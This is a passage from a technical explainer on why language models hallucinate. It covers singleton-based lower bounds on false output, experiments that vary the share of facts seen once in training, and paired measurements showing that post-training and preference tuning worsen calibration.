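The error rate is also an average over prompts from the training distribution, not over users' questions. Someone who asks the memorising algorithm only about celebrities never gets a wrong date, whatever its overall error rate.

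The theorem is also hard to apply to a real corpus because the Good–Turing estimate requires independent draws. If ten websites copy the same obituary, a fact originally reported once no longer counts as a singleton, and the estimate is too low. Developers remove many duplicates before training, which can make the estimate too high. If they removed every repetition of every fact, all the facts would be singletons and the estimate would be 1, whatever the true missing mass.

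More data of the same kind may not solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many power-law distributions, where a few items are very common and many are rare, a constant fraction of items appears only once however large the sample grows. They suggest that public meeting notes and minor posts contain many facts that appear only once. They guess that half of lunch posts might appear only once, which would make about half of a calibrated model's statements about lunches false.

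### Repeated facts, systematic facts and limited capacity

The singleton bounds make false output unavoidable only where the training data lack the information. They do not imply errors on facts that the training text repeats, and they do not apply to systematic facts, which follow from rules. Separate arguments show that a model must make errors if it cannot represent a rule, like the trigram model, or cannot compute an answer, as with the cipher.

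This explanation doesn't fit one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, the references to books, articles and court cases that models invent. In 2023, two lawyers and their firm had to pay a $5,000 fine after submitting legal research with invented cases. Most real publications appear in several places. Kalai and Vempala note that even an uncited paper is usually listed on its authors' web pages and in several indexes. The missing mass for references should therefore be low, except for very recent work.

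The paper suggests limited capacity as another possible cause. A model may have far more parameters than there are articles, but those parameters also have to store everything else it has learned. If this is the cause, letting the model consult a database should help, even one built only from its own training text. Such a database would be useless for a birthday that never appeared in that text. The paper doesn't test the suggestion.

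An example in the 2025 paper may be a case of this kind. Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different wrong title and the wrong year. The title probably appeared more than once in the training text, because university catalogues and personal websites commonly list dissertations, but nobody outside the companies can easily check this. We also can't tell from the example whether the models never saw the title or failed to retain it.

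Frequency matters in practice. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 work by Kandpal and colleagues as evidence that models recall rarely mentioned facts unreliably. Kalai and colleagues remark that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but they give no measurements. A correlation between frequency and accuracy does not show why rare facts produce more errors, because missing information and limited capacity would both have that effect. To separate the two causes, an experimenter has to know exactly how often each fact occurred in training and check whether the model still gets repeated facts wrong.

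### Training models on a controlled share of singletons

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) made a pool of true statements and copied each one a random number of times. They drew the number of copies from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. They then drew the training examples at random from the enlarged pool. By changing the shape of the Pareto distribution, they could vary the share of facts seen once while keeping the draws independent, as the theory requires.

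The simplest models tested were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The facts were entries from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Such a model can produce a false entry by following a film with its real director and then adding the genre of a different film by that director. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated entries that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

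When every fact appears only once in training, an error rate of 50% is well below the share of facts seen once, which is 100%. The bound allows this if the models are miscalibrated, and miscalibration did rise with that share. With 10,000 training examples, the bound implies a miscalibration of at least about 0.44 when every fact is seen once, provided its assumptions hold.

Because Miao and Kearns made the pool themselves, they knew the true probability of every statement and could calculate Mis directly. They sorted the statements into bins by the model's probability, with the lower limit of each bin at 90% of its upper limit. For cases where the true probabilities are unknown, they derived another version of the bound that replaces Mis with √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the bin frequencies in the training sample and the model's bin probabilities. This version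 adds sampling terms that come to about 0.15 with 200 bins, 10,000 examples and γ = 0.01, which would cancel more than half of a singleton share of 0.28. Miao and Kearns use the bound as a guide to what should happen and don't check the inequality strictly.

They also fine-tuned four transformer models with fewer than a billion parameters each: T5-Small, T5-Large, GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large. The training data were 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The share of training examples that were biographies appearing only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. When this share was lower, the models learned faster, generated fewer falsehoods and answered direct questions more accurately.

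This supports a link between frequency and accuracy, but it doesn't separate the two explanations. The number of examples was fixed, so a lower share of singletons meant fewer different biographies and more repetitions of each. That made the biographies easier to memorise and also reduced the missing mass.

### Repeating some examples on purpose

Miao and Kearns then tried to lower the rate of false output by making the models miscalibrated. In one run, they trained T5-Small on data in which 27.65% of the examples were singletons. For the last third of training, they repeated a randomly chosen 5% of the examples ten times each. The rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%, while miscalibration rose and stayed high. The bound allows this drop because higher miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate. The missing mass stayed the same, since copies of old examples contain no new facts.

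The results depended on the type of model. T5 processes its whole input with one network and generates text with another, while GPT-2 uses a single network that processes and generates text from left to right.

| Models | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small, T5-Large | little or no effect on false output | less false output (about 40% less in the T5-Small run) | little or no effect |
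| GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large | 8–10% less false output | more false output | little or no effect |

Most current chatbots are closer to GPT-2 in design, so the 8–10% figure is probably a better guide to them than the headline figure of 40%. Applying it to them is still a long extrapolation from small models fine-tuned on seven attributes to large models pretrained on much of the web.

Repetition left the model somewhat less accurate than ordinary training did. Miao and Kearns measured accuracy separately, by asking for a particular fact, such as a named person's birthday, and checking the model's most likely completion. After the repetition began, accuracy stayed at about the level it had already reached, while in the run without repetition it kept improving.

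The two measures differ because false output was counted in free generation, where the subject isn't specified. Extra copies make the model write more often about the repeated people, whom it has learned well, and less often about others. This lowers the share of false statements but does little to help a user who asks about someone else. The paper warns of this bias and compares it with "Golden Gate Claude", a demonstration version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features.

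Miao and Kearns chose the repeated examples at random. They suspect that repeating only the singletons would work better, since copies of a fact the model has already learned are partly wasted. They didn't test this, and they leave open whether heavy repetition would damage a model's grasp of rules, such as those of arithmetic.

### Unseen statements that turn out to be true

The regularity assumption implies that each unseen statement is so unlikely to be true that a model can almost never guess a new fact correctly. This is reasonable for facts such as what someone ate for lunch or when their birthday is. In science, existing data make some untested claims much more plausible than others, and Uzunoglu and colleagues extend the bound to this case.

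They divide the unseen statements into a "frontier" of plausible candidates and a much larger remainder to which the old assumptions apply. Given the training data, each candidate on the frontier has a probability between a and b of being true. The ratio of truths to falsehoods in the model's output from the frontier is then expected to lie between a/(1 − a) and b/(1 − b). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model should produce one falsehood for each true statement from the frontier. If every candidate has a one in ten chance, it should produce nine.

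Let D be the expected probability that the model generates a new truth, and ρ the share of its unseen output that falls outside the frontier. When the training set is large, falsehoods far outnumber facts, and no calibration bin mixes frontier candidates with known facts, the bounds are approximately

a × (1 − ρ) × (MF − Mis) ≤ D ≤ b × (MF + Mis)

With a = 0.1, b = 0.5, ρ = 0.5, MF = 0.20 and no miscalibration, D is between 0.01 and 0.10. So the singleton share sets a minimum for falsehoods and also limits discoveries, because falsehoods and discoveries both come from the missing mass.

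Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, on two tasks. In the first, the model had to propose a material's formula from its chemical elements, its target properties and a description of its crystal structure with the composition removed. Training used a database snapshot from November 2024, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot. In the second, the model had to propose a single change to a 200-base stretch of DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity in three cell types.

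The share of singletons in the training sets ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. In both tasks and both models, a higher share led to more correct answers on the test, whether the model had one attempt or sixteen. On further materials from the same snapshot as the training data, gpt-oss-20b's false output increased along with its discoveries, as the theory predicts.

Miscalibration weakened the relationship between the share of singletons and the number of discoveries. In the materials task, the experimenters trained gpt-oss-20b on its second set of examples three or five times instead of once. With this extra training, calibration error grew as the share of singletons rose, while the number of discoveries stayed roughly flat.

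Uzunoglu and colleagues tested a simpler explanation for the main result, that training sets with more singletons cover more kinds of material. They fixed the number of chemical systems, or combinations of elements, at 5,000 in 10,000 examples. Discoveries still increased as the share of singletons rose from 0% to 40%, so the number of systems can't explain the increase. The way the examples are spread among systems still could, because the other examples became more concentrated as singletons increased. With no singletons, each system had two examples. At 40%, 4,000 systems had one example each and 1,000 had six.

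The singletons here also differ from those in the theorems, which are facts that occur once in training. In the materials task, a singleton is a chemical system with a single training example. In the DNA task, it is a sequence that shares no more than 150 bases with any other in the training set. The Good–Turing method requires the share of singletons to estimate the missing mass of a natural source, and these shares do not, because the experimenters set them by hand. Both models had been post-trained before the experiment, so the results are not direct evidence about base models.

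## Calibration measured before and after post-training

The lower bounds on false output apply to calibrated base models, but most people use post-trained ones. Measuring how post-training affects calibration requires testing the same model before and after, with the same questions and the same method of measuring confidence. Most such comparisons find worse calibration after post-training, with expected calibration error (ECE) rising by between about 0.05 and more than 0.35.

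### Early measurements

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. They measured the probabilities the models assigned to option letters on BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, and on MMLU, which has four-option questions from 57 subjects. The largest model was well calibrated on both, and on a set of logic questions that are hard for language models. Including five worked examples in the prompt improved calibration further. But when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

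They also tested P(True), the probability the model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. On answers written by people, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Its own answers were harder to judge. Without worked examples, P(True) on them was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated, but with twenty examples it was reasonably calibrated. So a base model's calibration depends on the prompt as well as on its training.

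Kadavath and colleagues tested post-trained models only once in their paper, in what they called a "quick experiment". The models had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores the responses. Their calibration looked very poor, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it on three sets of questions. At this temperature, each option's probability is raised to the power 1/2.5, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. If a model gives one of four options 95% and divides the rest evenly, the 95% becomes about 63%. Accuracy doesn't change, because the options stay in the same order. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no single temperature could correct.

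OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) also found that calibration was worse after RLHF than before. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) credits the report with observing this effect first, although Kadavath and colleagues had described it a year earlier. The GPT-4 comparison used the probabilities of multiple-choice option letters, so it doesn't show how well calibrated the model is when it answers in free text or states its confidence as a percentage.

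### Six open models in both forms

The most detailed paired comparison is the 2026 paper by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. They used MMLU to test the base and post-trained versions of a smaller and a larger model from each of three families (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3). They ran each post-trained version twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. This separates the effect of post-training from that of the format.

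The table gives their results for option letters. The model names include the number of parameters in billions (B), and the last row averages the six models.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained in chat format | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained with plain prompt | ECE, post-trained in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
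| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 68.1% | 72.9% | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

With the plain prompt, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and ECE by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. Most of the loss of calibration therefore comes from post-training and would remain if users dropped the chat format.

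The change in calibration error after post-training varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.057 to 0.109, while Gemma 3 4B went from 0.062 to 0.421. In every family, the larger post-trained model had the lower calibration error. Size might explain this, but the larger models also made fewer mistakes, which limits how overconfident they can be.

Gemma 3 4B seems to have reached that limit. A model that is certain of every answer and right 58% of the time has an ECE of 0.42 if we count only the answers it chooses. If we count all four options, the ECE is 0.21, because the zeros it gives to the other options are mostly right. The paper describes counting all four options, but its reported ECE of 0.421 fits counting only the chosen answers. So does its Brier score of 0.416, which is too high for an average over four options at this accuracy. If the table counts only chosen answers,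 the post-trained Gemma 3 4B is nearly certain of every answer it chooses. Its Brier score would have been 0.24 if it had given each of those answers 58% confidence.

The test also appears to have used only 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Fifteen of the paper's 18 accuracy figures are exact multiples of 1/285. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of a few hundredths by chance. The base models' calibration errors are therefore hard to distinguish from zero, and ranking the models by them is not very informative. The increases of 0.10 or more after post-training are too large to explain by chance.

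### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the model directly how confident it was that each of a question's four options was correct, using P(True), a stated percentage and a stated phrase. A calibrated model should give most options low confidence, since three in four are wrong.

For the post-trained models in the chat format, they tried two versions of the prompt. One placed the answer in the assistant's turn, as though the model had just given it. The other placed the same answer in the user's turn. The average ECEs were:

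| Reading | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, answer in the assistant's turn | Post-trained, answer in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on the reading, when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than in the user's. ECE was also higher in all 18 combinations of model and reading, and the difference was statistically significant in 15. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead.

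However, the prompts for stated confidence differed in wording as well as position. One version asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered more. The model also hadn't chosen most of the answers that the prompt attributed to it. In further tests on grade-school mathematics, common misconceptions and MMLU questions without answer options, the average differences were in the same direction, although some were close to zero for individual models.

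The base model had a lower ECE than its post-trained version in every comparison where the answer was in the assistant's turn or the prompt was plain. When the answer was in the user's turn, the post-trained model had the lower ECE in nine of 18 comparisons, including five of six for stated phrases. For Qwen3 30B, for example, the ECE of the phrases was 0.359 in the base model and 0.131 in the post-trained one. In normal use, these base models are therefore better calibrated on every reading, but a change of prompt can reverse this.

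"Better" is also relative here, because an ECE of 0.393 for the percentages that base models state is very poor. Base models were well calibrated on option letters, and four of the six also had reason to look good on P(True), with errors between 0.02 and 0.14. Log-loss training directly trains the probability a model assigns to an answer, but it does much less to make the percentage the model states about that answer accurate, since people rarely write such percentages after exam questions.

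### Separating the stages of post-training

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran the stages of post-training themselves to find out which one worsens calibration. They started from LLaMA-7B, a base model, and measured calibration on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and the option letter for MMLU questions.

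The supervised fine-tuning experiments used two sets of instructions with example responses. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca from 175 tasks written by people, and volunteers wrote OpenAssistant. Ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most, and the harm grew with each of three passes through the data. OpenAssistant did less harm, and the first pass improved calibration on MMLU, but later passes undid the gain. With LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed, further passes often changed the ECE by only about 0.001.

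Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the model tuned on Alpaca and found no significant further loss of calibration. This seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three Mistral models, in which the supervised version stayed fairly well calibrated and preference tuning caused the loss. But Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the RLHF stage, which limits how much training can change a model, and they started from a model that was already miscalibrated. The two experiments also measured confidence differently, one from single tokens and the other from the share of samples that agree. Neither experiment is enough to show which stage generally harms calibration more.

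The effect of supervised fine-tuning also varies with the data and the model. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, plotted calibration curves on MMLU for several open models with and without instruction tuning. The tuned versions were visibly overconfident, whatever data their developers had used. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned base models themselves on three sets of instructions, with these errors on MMLU:

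| Model | ECE after Alpaca | ECE after Tulu 3 | ECE after OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 | 0.096 | 0.071 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 | 0.341 | 0.353 |

The choice of fine-tuning data changes the calibration error by a factor of three for Llama 3 8B but makes almost no difference for Gemma 2 2B. The comparison is between kinds of fine-tuning and leaves out the base models' errors, but it suggests that Alpaca is an unfavourable case. The finding that supervised fine-tuning is the main cause of miscalibration is based partly on Alpaca.

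Zhu and colleagues also followed calibration during pretraining in the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight sizes had an ECE below 0.1 when predicting the next token of ordinary text. In the model they followed through training, ECE fell early and stayed low while accuracy kept rising. This fits the argument that a weak model can be well calibrated. On MMLU, none of the Pythia models did much better than guessing, but the larger ones had lower calibration error because they were less confident in their guesses.

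### The disagreement over stated confidence

If post-training distorts a model's probabilities, a user might do better to ask the model how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that this often works. They tested five post-trained models on trivia (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). For each question they compared two readings. One was the share of ten sampled responses that gave the most common answer, and the other was a percentage that the model stated along with its answer. The ECEs were:

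| Model | TriviaQA, samples | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, samples | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, samples | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
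| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

The stated percentage had the lower error in 12 of the 15 cases, though often by little. The improvement was larger when the prompt asked for four guesses, each with a probability, and the experimenters kept the most probable one. With this method, GPT-4's error on SciQ fell from 0.201 to 0.056. Asking the model to reason before it stated its confidence did not help.

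The sampled readings may have been at a disadvantage, since ten samples inflate the largest group's share more than 50 samples do. When two answers are equally likely, the larger group's share of ten samples averages about 62% rather than 50%. Tian and colleagues repeated the ChatGPT test with 20 samples and found no meaningful improvement, so the small number of samples can't be the whole explanation. For the Claude models, they also kept a default setting that drops unlikely tokens, which makes samples agree more often than they would under the model's unaltered probabilities.

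These results seem to contradict the 2026 study, where post-trained models had an average ECE of 0.608 for stated percentages, perhaps because the two experiments asked different questions. Tian and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had proposed, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options. A model that always states 90% would have an ECE of 0.02 on trivia if 88% of its answers were right. Its ECE would be 0.65 if it were asked about four options, of which one is right.

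The post-trained models in the 2026 study came close to this pattern. When the answers were in the assistant's turn, confidence in a question's four options added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the reading, instead of 100%. At 315%, the average confidence per option is 79%, but only 25% of options are right, so the ECE must be at least 0.54. A user who asks about a single answer would not see this inconsistency.

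The models and procedures differed too. Tian and colleagues tested large commercial models and Llama 2, and let them write their percentages freely. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took the probability of each permitted percentage, corrected it for how likely that percentage was without the question, and chose the percentage with the highest corrected probability.

The two findings are therefore compatible. Tian and colleagues compared two ways of reading confidence from post-trained models, but did not test whether base models state their confidence better or worse. The only model they compared before and after RLHF was Llama 2 70B, and they compared only its probabilities, which RLHF generally made less calibrated. The 2026 study compared base and post-trained models on each reading, but did not measure how often repeated samples agree. Its figures of 0.220 for option letters and 0.608 for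 stated percentages do not show which reading is better for a post-trained model, because the letters appear to have been scored only on chosen answers.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Calibration is different from ranking, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Cox and colleagues measured ranking but called it calibration. They used AUROC, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation.

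A model can have either property without the other. Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly. If it gives every answer a confidence of 50%, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. If it gives every right answer 99% and every wrong one 98%, its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is close to 0.49.

Kadavath and colleagues found a milder case of this when they trained a model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. After training on trivia alone, the model separated the arithmetic problems it could solve from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.928, but its probabilities on arithmetic were poor, with a Brier score of 0.194. Training on arithmetic and other tasks as well raised the AUROC only to 0.987 but cut the Brier score to 0.042, which suggests that the model could already rank the problems and mostly lacked the right scale.

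A model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than confidence estimated from repeated samples, but worse at ranking answers. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by keeping only a model's most confident answers, calculating their accuracy, and averaging over every possible cut-off. For Llama 2 70B Chat on TriviaQA, using stated percentages instead of repeated samples reduced the ECE from 0.151 to 0.071, but also reduced the ranking score from 0.865 to 0.793. Repeated samples would therefore be better here for choosing the least certain answers to send to a human checker, while stated percentages would be better for estimating how often the answers are wrong.

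Post-training can damage ranking as well. Cox and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, using how widely 12 sampled responses differed in meaning as the measure of uncertainty. These are their AUROCs as percentages:

| Sampling | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, 12 responses | 87.5 | 79.2 | 77.8 | 68.1 |
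| Six paraphrases, 2 responses each | 88.1 | 83.6 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

Paraphrasing hardly changed the results for the base model, but it roughly halved the chat model's disadvantage. The chat model's answers also varied more between wordings, relative to their total variation, so agreement among its answers to a single wording predicted correctness less reliably. The experiment tested one small model at a temperature of 0.6, which makes samples agree more than they would at 1. It is evidence of worse ranking after post-training, but it doesn't measure the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

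A single change of scale, such as a higher temperature, can remove overconfidence that is similar across questions, but it can do little for a model that is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved answers from the assistant's turn to the user's, confidence fell, but the confidence levels for right and wrong answers still overlapped heavily.

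### Closed models

There is little published evidence on the calibration of the leading commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the developers' reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the reports gave a calibration result, although all gave scores on dozens of other tests. They describe the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases, so calibration figures for other models may well exist.

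Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU was 8 to 11 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's turn. The difference was in the same direction for open models. This comparison doesn't show how well calibrated GPT-5.2 is under either prompt, or what post-training changed.

Researchers need the base model to measure how post-training changed calibration. If the developer keeps it private, others can measure only the final model. An overconfident final model might have had a well-calibrated base model or a poorly calibrated one, and a well-calibrated final model might have kept its base model's calibration or lost it in one stage of post-training and regained it in another. Many commercial models also don't give users token probabilities, so users can measure confidence only by sampling repeatedly or by asking the model to state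 it.

Developers have the model from both before and after post-training and could publish the comparison, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most of the tests in these reports already have clear standards for correct answers. A developer would only have to record the model's confidence in each answer.

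## How preference tuning changes a model's probabilities

Post-training more than tripled the average calibration error on option letters in the six open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested. Preference tuning is a plausible cause, because it replaces log-loss with an objective that doesn't reward accurate probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning still uses log-loss, so any harm it does to calibration needs a different explanation.

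### The objective and its solution

In RLHF, a reward model trained on people's preferences gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started from. If π_ref is the starting model and π the new one, training maximises

(average of r(x, y) over responses from π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

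The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π* multiplies each response's probability under π_ref by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging this formula gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and substituting that into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

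Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The first answer's odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e² ≈ 11.1, so its probability becomes 0.92. It is still the more likely answer, so top-answer accuracy doesn't change. But if that answer is right 60% of the time, the model is now overconfident by 0.32, and its expected log-loss has risen from 0.67 to 1.05.

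If the right answer is always one of the two, a single sampled response is right 58% of the time after preference tuning, up from 52%, because the tuned model gives the less likely answer less often.

Developers often use a much smaller β. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) set the initial β to 0.01 for one model and 0.05 for another. With β at 0.01, a reward difference of 0.02 multiplies the odds by e², and a difference of 1 would multiply them by e¹⁰⁰. Training normally stops long before it reaches such a solution, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

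### Why reward is not a proper score

The average reward is linear in the model's probabilities, so without the penalty the model would do best by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Similarly, a forecaster scored on absolute error does best by claiming certainty. The penalty keeps the model from doing this, but it pulls the model towards its old probabilities rather than the observed frequencies.

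Even a perfectly accurate reward can make a model overconfident. For example, a model might be unable to tell apart a set of questions on which the first of two answers is right 60% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the two answers have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. A model that initially gives the first answer a probability of 0.60 ends at 0.69 if β is 0.5, and at 0.92 if β is 0.1. On such a set, a calibrated model stays calibrated only if both answers have the same average reward.

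Preference tuning can also make a model underconfident. Suppose the reward is higher by 1 for the right answer, β is 0.5, and the model does learn to tell the questions apart. Tuning then raises the right answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.92 on some questions and from 0.40 to 0.83 on others. The model is underconfident because its top answer is always right but has a probability below 1.

Rewarding a style need not change how likely a model is to give one answer rather than another. If a reward model favours full sentences, and the language model expresses each of two answers in a full sentence half the time, the reward increases both answers' total weights by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

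Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model because it rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy itself. It treats β log(π/π_ref) as the reward and trains π so that differences in this quantity between responses predict which one people chose. The loss is log-loss, which is a proper scoring rule, but it scores predictions of people's preferences and so gives the model no incentive to match the probability that an answer is true.

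### When a temperature can undo the change

A temperature T divides the logarithm of the odds between two answers by T, whereas preference tuning adds the reward difference divided by β. With β at 0.5, a temperature of 5.93 restores the first question below but not the others:

| Old probability of the first answer | Its reward advantage | After tuning | After tuning, with T = 5.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
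| 0.60 | +1 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | +1 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | −1 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

One temperature can restore the old probabilities everywhere only if the reward differences are proportional to the old log-odds, as they would be if the reward model simply gave higher scores to answers that were already more likely under the starting model. To fit this pattern, the second question would need a reward advantage of about 5.4. In Kadavath and colleagues' quick experiment, a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the RLHF models' calibration, so the distortion may have been close to this pattern.

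In the third row, tuning has reversed the order of the answers, and changing the temperature cannot restore the original order. The reversal may be an improvement. Calibration then requires confidence to match the new answer's accuracy, so the old probability is no longer the right target.

### Preference collapse

Reward models usually assume that a reward difference of d means people prefer the better response with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 73% for a difference of 1. If two responses start with equal probabilities and β is 0.5, the tuned model gives the preferred one 88% of their combined probability. Only β = 1 would reproduce the 73%, and any smaller value overshoots it. Xiao and colleagues call this overshoot preference collapse in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. DPO can overshoot further when the data contain only one judgement for each pair, because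 its loss keeps falling as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the other.

Xiao and colleagues propose that the collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model gives most of its probability to one letter whether or not that answer is right. This is plausible, but they don't isolate the collapse as the cause, as they might have done by training with several values of β and comparing the results.

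They also chose their four models partly because these were poorly calibrated. Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1 8B did fairly well in their tests, which doesn't fit their description of the problem as universal. They list Vicuna 7B as an RLHF model, but they describe it in their appendix as a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 shared conversations, so its calibration error is weak evidence about preference tuning.

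Their remedy is more log-loss training. They fine-tuned each model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, computing the loss only on the letter of the right answer. They then tested it on 2,000 questions from the same three sources and 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Each cell gives the ECE on the same sources, then on ARC-Challenge:

| Model | Before correction | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Fine-tuning on answer letters |
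|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.190 / 0.101 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.122 / 0.082 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.101 / 0.050 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.187 / 0.112 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

Fine-tuning gave the lowest error on the original sources for all four models. On ARC-Challenge, a single temperature worked about as well as fine-tuning for Llama and better for Vicuna, but it left most of the error in OLMo and Mistral. A temperature that suits one set of questions may not suit another, as the worked example suggests.

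The fine-tuning result fits the theory, since training with a proper score on relevant questions should restore calibration. But this training would probably work whatever had caused the miscalibration, so the result isn't evidence for preference collapse in particular. The fine-tuning also seems to preserve the chat quality that preference tuning was meant to improve. With GPT-4 as judge, the corrected models' chat responses beat those of the original models in 46% to 62% of comparisons.

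A second version also trained on the text of the questions and added a term that penalises calibration error. Xiao and colleagues argue that this version needs the term because a model cannot be perfectly calibrated above some critical accuracy. The argument holds only if the network can't change its confidence without changing its answers. If it can, it could give every top answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, which would make the ECE zero at any accuracy. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, the term changed the calibration error by less than 0.002 in three of the four models and lowered their accuracy by three to eight points. In the fourth, Vicuna, it reduced the error from 0.122 to 0.047 but lowered accuracy by 23 points.

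### Reward models that favour stated confidence

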